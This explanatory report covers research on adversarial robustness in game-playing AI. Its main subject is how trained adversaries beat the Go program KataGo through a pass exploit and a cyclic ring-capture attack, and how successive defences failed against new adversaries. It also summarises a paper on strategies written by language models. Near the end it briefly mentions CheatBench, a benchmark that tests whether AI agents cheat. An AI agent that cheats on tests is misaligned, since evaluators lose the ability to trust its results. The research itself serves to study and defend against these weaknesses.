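*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average and worst-case results separately. Language models write strategies in plain words for 13 games and negotiations, including Connect Four, a simple form of poker and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same language model then carries out all the strategies, so differences in the results come from the strategies.

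Tournament strength is a method's average score against the eight other methods. To measure robustness, the researchers freeze a strategy and have a language model write a counter-strategy, which it revises over ten rounds after seeing how the matches went. Robustness is the frozen strategy's lowest score in any round.

The paper's own method, MAFP, adapts fictitious play, an old procedure for finding equilibria. In each round, a language model writes a strategy for each side that responds to a summary of all the strategies the other side has tried so far. A variant, MAFP-Last, responds only to the other side's latest strategy.

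| Method | Tournament strength | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| MAFP | 0.533 | 0.421 |
| Reasoning about the opponent | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| One attempt by the same model | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Debate between models | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| MAFP-Last | 0.491 | 0.374 |

*Averages over 13 games and negotiations, for five of the nine methods.*

MAFP is only slightly stronger in the tournament than the method that reasons about the opponent, but it is clearly more robust. MAFP-Last ranks sixth of the nine methods in strength and second in robustness. Its second place comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored 0.469 and no other method scored above 0.133. Without that game, it would drop to seventh in robustness. Betraying the other player always scores higher within a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and MAFP-Last ended up betraying every time, which leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. An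 average over 13 games can therefore obscure which games an agent is robust in, just as an average over opponents can obscure which ones beat it.

The robustness scores are probably too low in absolute terms, because the measure takes the lowest score from ten rounds of only four matches each. If a round's score comes from just those four matches, a strategy with an even chance of beating every possible opponent would have an average robustness of about 0.14 in a game without draws. This problem affects all nine methods, so comparing them is still useful, but replaying the worst round would give a fairer figure.

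Shen and colleagues consider ten rounds enough for most methods, because the lowest scores usually came in rounds two to four and later revisions often made the attacker weaker. This shows that the attacker had stopped improving, but an opponent trained over thousands of games, like those in Pong and the card game, might still find a better counter-strategy.

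## Opponents trained to beat the Go program KataGo

The trained opponents in the previous section exposed weaknesses in agents for Pong and a card game. Even an agent that beats the best human players can have such a weakness. In 2017, an agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee defeated professional players, but one player then discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage made the agent stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side.

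The most thorough tests of this kind concern KataGo, a free program for the board game Go that David Wu published in 2019. KataGo plays far better than any person, but researchers have trained opponents that beat it in most games. Amateurs can beat those opponents.

### Go, self-play and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

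KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses both in a search that tries out sequences of moves. Visits measure the amount of search, and each visit adds roughly one position to the search. With a single visit, KataGo does not search and chooses its move from the network's output alone.

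Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the best KataGo network of 2022 was about as strong as a top-100 European player when it played without search, and stronger than any person when it used more than about 128 visits per move.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary to beat it. In a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can also run KataGo's network on any position, but it has no access to the network's weights.

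In self-play, a program predicts the other side's moves with its own network, which works because both sides are the same player. The adversary needs a different method because KataGo plays quite differently. Its search builds each sequence of moves as follows:

1. On its own turns, it chooses a move using its own network and the results of the search so far.
2. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network and draws a reply from the probabilities.
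3. When it reaches a new position, it estimates its chance of winning from there.

After 600 search visits, the adversary usually plays the move it has explored most. It models KataGo without search, which is accurate when KataGo does not search but underestimates KataGo when it does. The adversary could simulate KataGo's full search instead, but this would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

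The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. To give it a chance of winning early on, the researchers used a curriculum in which it first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the 2022 network without search, the researchers increased KataGo's visits step by step, up to 131,072 per move. Samvelyan points out that this kind of test takes a lot of computation compared with MADRID's search for football positions, which trains no opponent.

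### A win through the scoring rule

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, an empty area does not count for KataGo while enemy stones remain in it, so the adversary won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, one move before it lost by 86.

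Human players would normally agree to remove the scattered stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and that they had set it to follow them. The failure is therefore real but narrow, because the attack no longer worked once KataGo searched 32 visits per move. The researchers also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the pass could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

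### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This adversary exploits a different weakness, which does not depend on how the game is scored. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

In one game, KataGo at 1,600 visits estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary gradually enclosed the ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After that, the ring could not escape, and its loss decided the game.

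In the games it loses this way, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. Wu suggests that the network estimates how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and rates the group as much safer than it is. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing one or two stones breaks the ring but barely affects the real situation, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the position very differently before and after the change. This shows that the ring shape causes the error, though the double counting remains a hypothesis.

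| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

*Results of the cyclic adversary against the 2022 network without the passing rule.*

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but even the low end of that range is above half. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

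Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to about 10%.

The adversary trained for about 545 million steps, and for nearly 500 million of them it struggled against KataGo with search. Its win rate at 4,096 visits then rose steeply. Testers who had stopped halfway would probably have missed the weakness and concluded that search protects KataGo.

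### Why more search does not solve the problem

More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had played the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

An adversary that trains against more search learns to set deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 wins by an earlier adversary over KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final adversary over KataGo at 10 million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture of the ring against the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves before it against the final one. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

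### Ratings cannot describe these results

The cyclic adversary plays badly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it both as Black and as White. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it used KataGo's network to predict people's replies. This may have weakened it, but Wang and colleagues doubt it made much difference.

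Tseng and colleagues' estimates put the 2022 network at 4,096 visits at about 5,120 Elo points, on a scale where the highest human rating ever was 3,877. If the adversary beats this network 97.3% of the time, the Elo formula puts its own rating higher by

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623

which makes about 5,750. Yet its games against people place it far below any professional. No single rating can account for both results, just as in rock-paper-scissors.

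KataGo's rating still predicts its results against ordinary strong players, but not how badly it can do against an opponent trained to beat it. Ratings did predict the worst win rates in the previous section's StarCraft II pool, but no opponent in that pool was trained to beat one particular agent.

The trained adversary did worse against a very early, weaker KataGo network than against the strongest one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the early network's habit of making many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happen to save the ring.

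### People and other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would practically never lose with that advantage. He used the same attack to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched with 100,000 visits per move.

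The trained adversary itself transfers less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, a program that had beaten top professionals. Even these few wins are surprising for a player at beginner level. One reason for the low win rates is that the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict every reply, even when it is playing a different program. A person who understands the strategy can adjust it to a new opponent, and other people have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

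Before those results, Wang had seen FineArt misjudge only individual ring positions, and he cautioned that this did not prove anyone could bring about such a position in a game. MADRID's football positions likewise do not prove that the agent would lose a match. The games won against KataGo do show that an opponent can bring about positions it misjudges, since each game begins with an ordinary opening position and contains only legal moves.

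### Old adversaries and new ones

A repaired agent can beat its old adversary and still lose to a new one, so a rematch, though the simplest test, is not enough. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper. If the developer retrains the agent to always play scissors, it beats that opponent in every round but loses every round to a new opponent that always plays rock, so it is exactly as exploitable as before.

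Retraining an agent changes which strategy works best against it, so testers have to train a new adversary too. The old adversary's win rate only shows whether the retrained agent can stop a strategy the developer already knew about, often one whose positions the agent has practised.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences with new adversaries. For each defence, they trained an earlier adversary further against a frozen copy of the defended network.

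| Defended network | Older adversary | New adversary | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 GPU-days |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 GPU-days |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 GPU-days |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 409 GPU-days |

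*Adversary's win rate, with the defended network's visits per move in brackets. A GPU-day is one day of work by a V100 graphics processor. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues.*

The new adversaries always faced at least as much search as the older ones, so the difference in search cannot explain their success.

### First defence: hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting some of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He had spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share of games starting from ring positions was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

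This was enough to stop the original adversary, which won 5.9% of games against the May 2023 network without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The change lowered its win rate against the original 2022 network from 97% to 56%.

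KataGo continued to train on such positions. Tseng and colleagues attacked its December 2023 network with a new cyclic adversary, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary uses an attack that needs no ring and makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly. KataGo would have to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so a group that the adversary had seemed certain to lose survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the search KataGo needs to surpass people, but it worked much less well with more search.

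Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Tests with only the first two adversaries would not have revealed this weakness.

That adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for the one trained against the December network. This does not show that the May network was easier to beat, because the newer adversary also did better against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits while the older one won 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the older adversary happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. As with the card-game attackers, luck in the adversary's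 training affects how vulnerable an agent appears.

### Second defence: nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this over multiple rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, which helped it keep its general strength.

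After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games if it searched at all deeply. But it rarely won every game against any of them, even though they were weak players. The adversary trained in the ninth round, which KataGo had not practised against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries captured rings, but they varied the size and place of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person defending against them.

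The researchers also trained two adversaries outside this sequence. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The ninth adversary shows that the defence did not work at high search, but a tester with only these two would have concluded that it did.

Similarly, in rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the new adversary did poorly once KataGo searched a little. Those three versions looked robust, but the ninth adversary later beat them all.

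The defence also left the final network about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, and it lost 66% of its games against the original. The adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days of computation, compared with 282 for KataGo's side. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation, so that a network can train against many more of them. The alternative is a training method that teaches a network the general idea from a few examples, since KataGo still misjudges new kinds of ring after seeing many others.

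### Third defence: a vision transformer

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu had proposed that such a network judges groups by a local rule it has learned, and that this rule fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the error.

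Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with such a network from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that at 65,536 visits it is slightly stronger than the best human players. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. KataGo's developer also classed this as a cyclic attack in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI.

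The transformer makes the error even on a small board. In one 11-by-11 position that Black should win, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers broke the ring by changing one stone, that estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never benefit from building or attacking rings. They have not tested this explanation, and a much deeper transformer might still do better.

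### The cost of finding an attack

One objection to these results is that real opponents rarely have such good conditions. The original adversary trained on about a million games and could run KataGo's network at any time, and KataGo never changed in response. This training would be much harder against a private program that limits the number of games, or one that its developer updates every week. The old adversaries' low win rates against newer networks show that updates help somewhat.

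The objection is weak for KataGo itself, because anyone can download the program and train against it. Also, only the search for the attack needs these conditions. Pelrine's wins show that once someone has found the attack, a person can use it against a program without running that program's network.

Tseng and colleagues base a measure of robustness on this objection. They measure the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats the agent in a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. If the agent is robust, this training should take a lot of computation. An experiment can only set an upper limit on the amount needed, because an attack that takes less computation than the one it found may always exist.

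They measure the computation used to train an adversary as a percentage of the computation used to train the agent. Achieving a 50% win rate never requires more than 100%, since an attacker could repeat the agent's own training to get an equal player. The adversaries that succeeded against defended versions of KataGo used between 5% and 26%, including all the earlier training they built on.

The vision transformer is an exception. It had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and its adversary used more than four times as much compute in total. This comparison therefore does not show that the transformer takes little compute to beat. Better evidence of its weakness is that it loses to a trick that beginners can see through.

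### Rare positions and deliberate opponents

A second objection is that rings are rare in normal games. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's average strength is the more useful figure for someone who uses it to study ordinary games.

But, as with TiZero's weaknesses in football, the attack becomes more common once opponents know about the weakness, because they can try the attack in every game. Against such opponents, a trained adversary's win rate is a better guide to how the agent will perform than the agent's average over ordinary games.

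Every imperfect player has some opponent that can beat it, and nobody expects KataGo to play perfectly. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a second, more modest standard, which they call human robustness. An agent fails it if, at some point in a game the agent would lose, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably win. None of the defended networks meets this standard. In the cyclic attacks, the person could usually just capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

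### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run was still going in 2026, and the release notes for version 1.16.5 invite volunteers to donate computing time to it. By September the program had reached version 1.18.2. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, uses that version as its Go opponent. The agent starts from one of 20 favourable positions and has at most eight moves to make KataGo resign. The test relies on KataGo as a strong player and does not check whether the cyclic attack still works.

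KataGo also gained support for transformer networks in 2026. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that this change alone would not remove the weakness, although their transformer was smaller and had far less training than KataGo's main networks.

The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how easily an adversary could beat a current one. Losses by the older adversaries to a current network would be weak evidence of its robustness, because the May 2024 network also beat older adversaries almost every time. Continuing to train the latest adversary against a current network would be a better first check. The last time, this training took 293 GPU-days.
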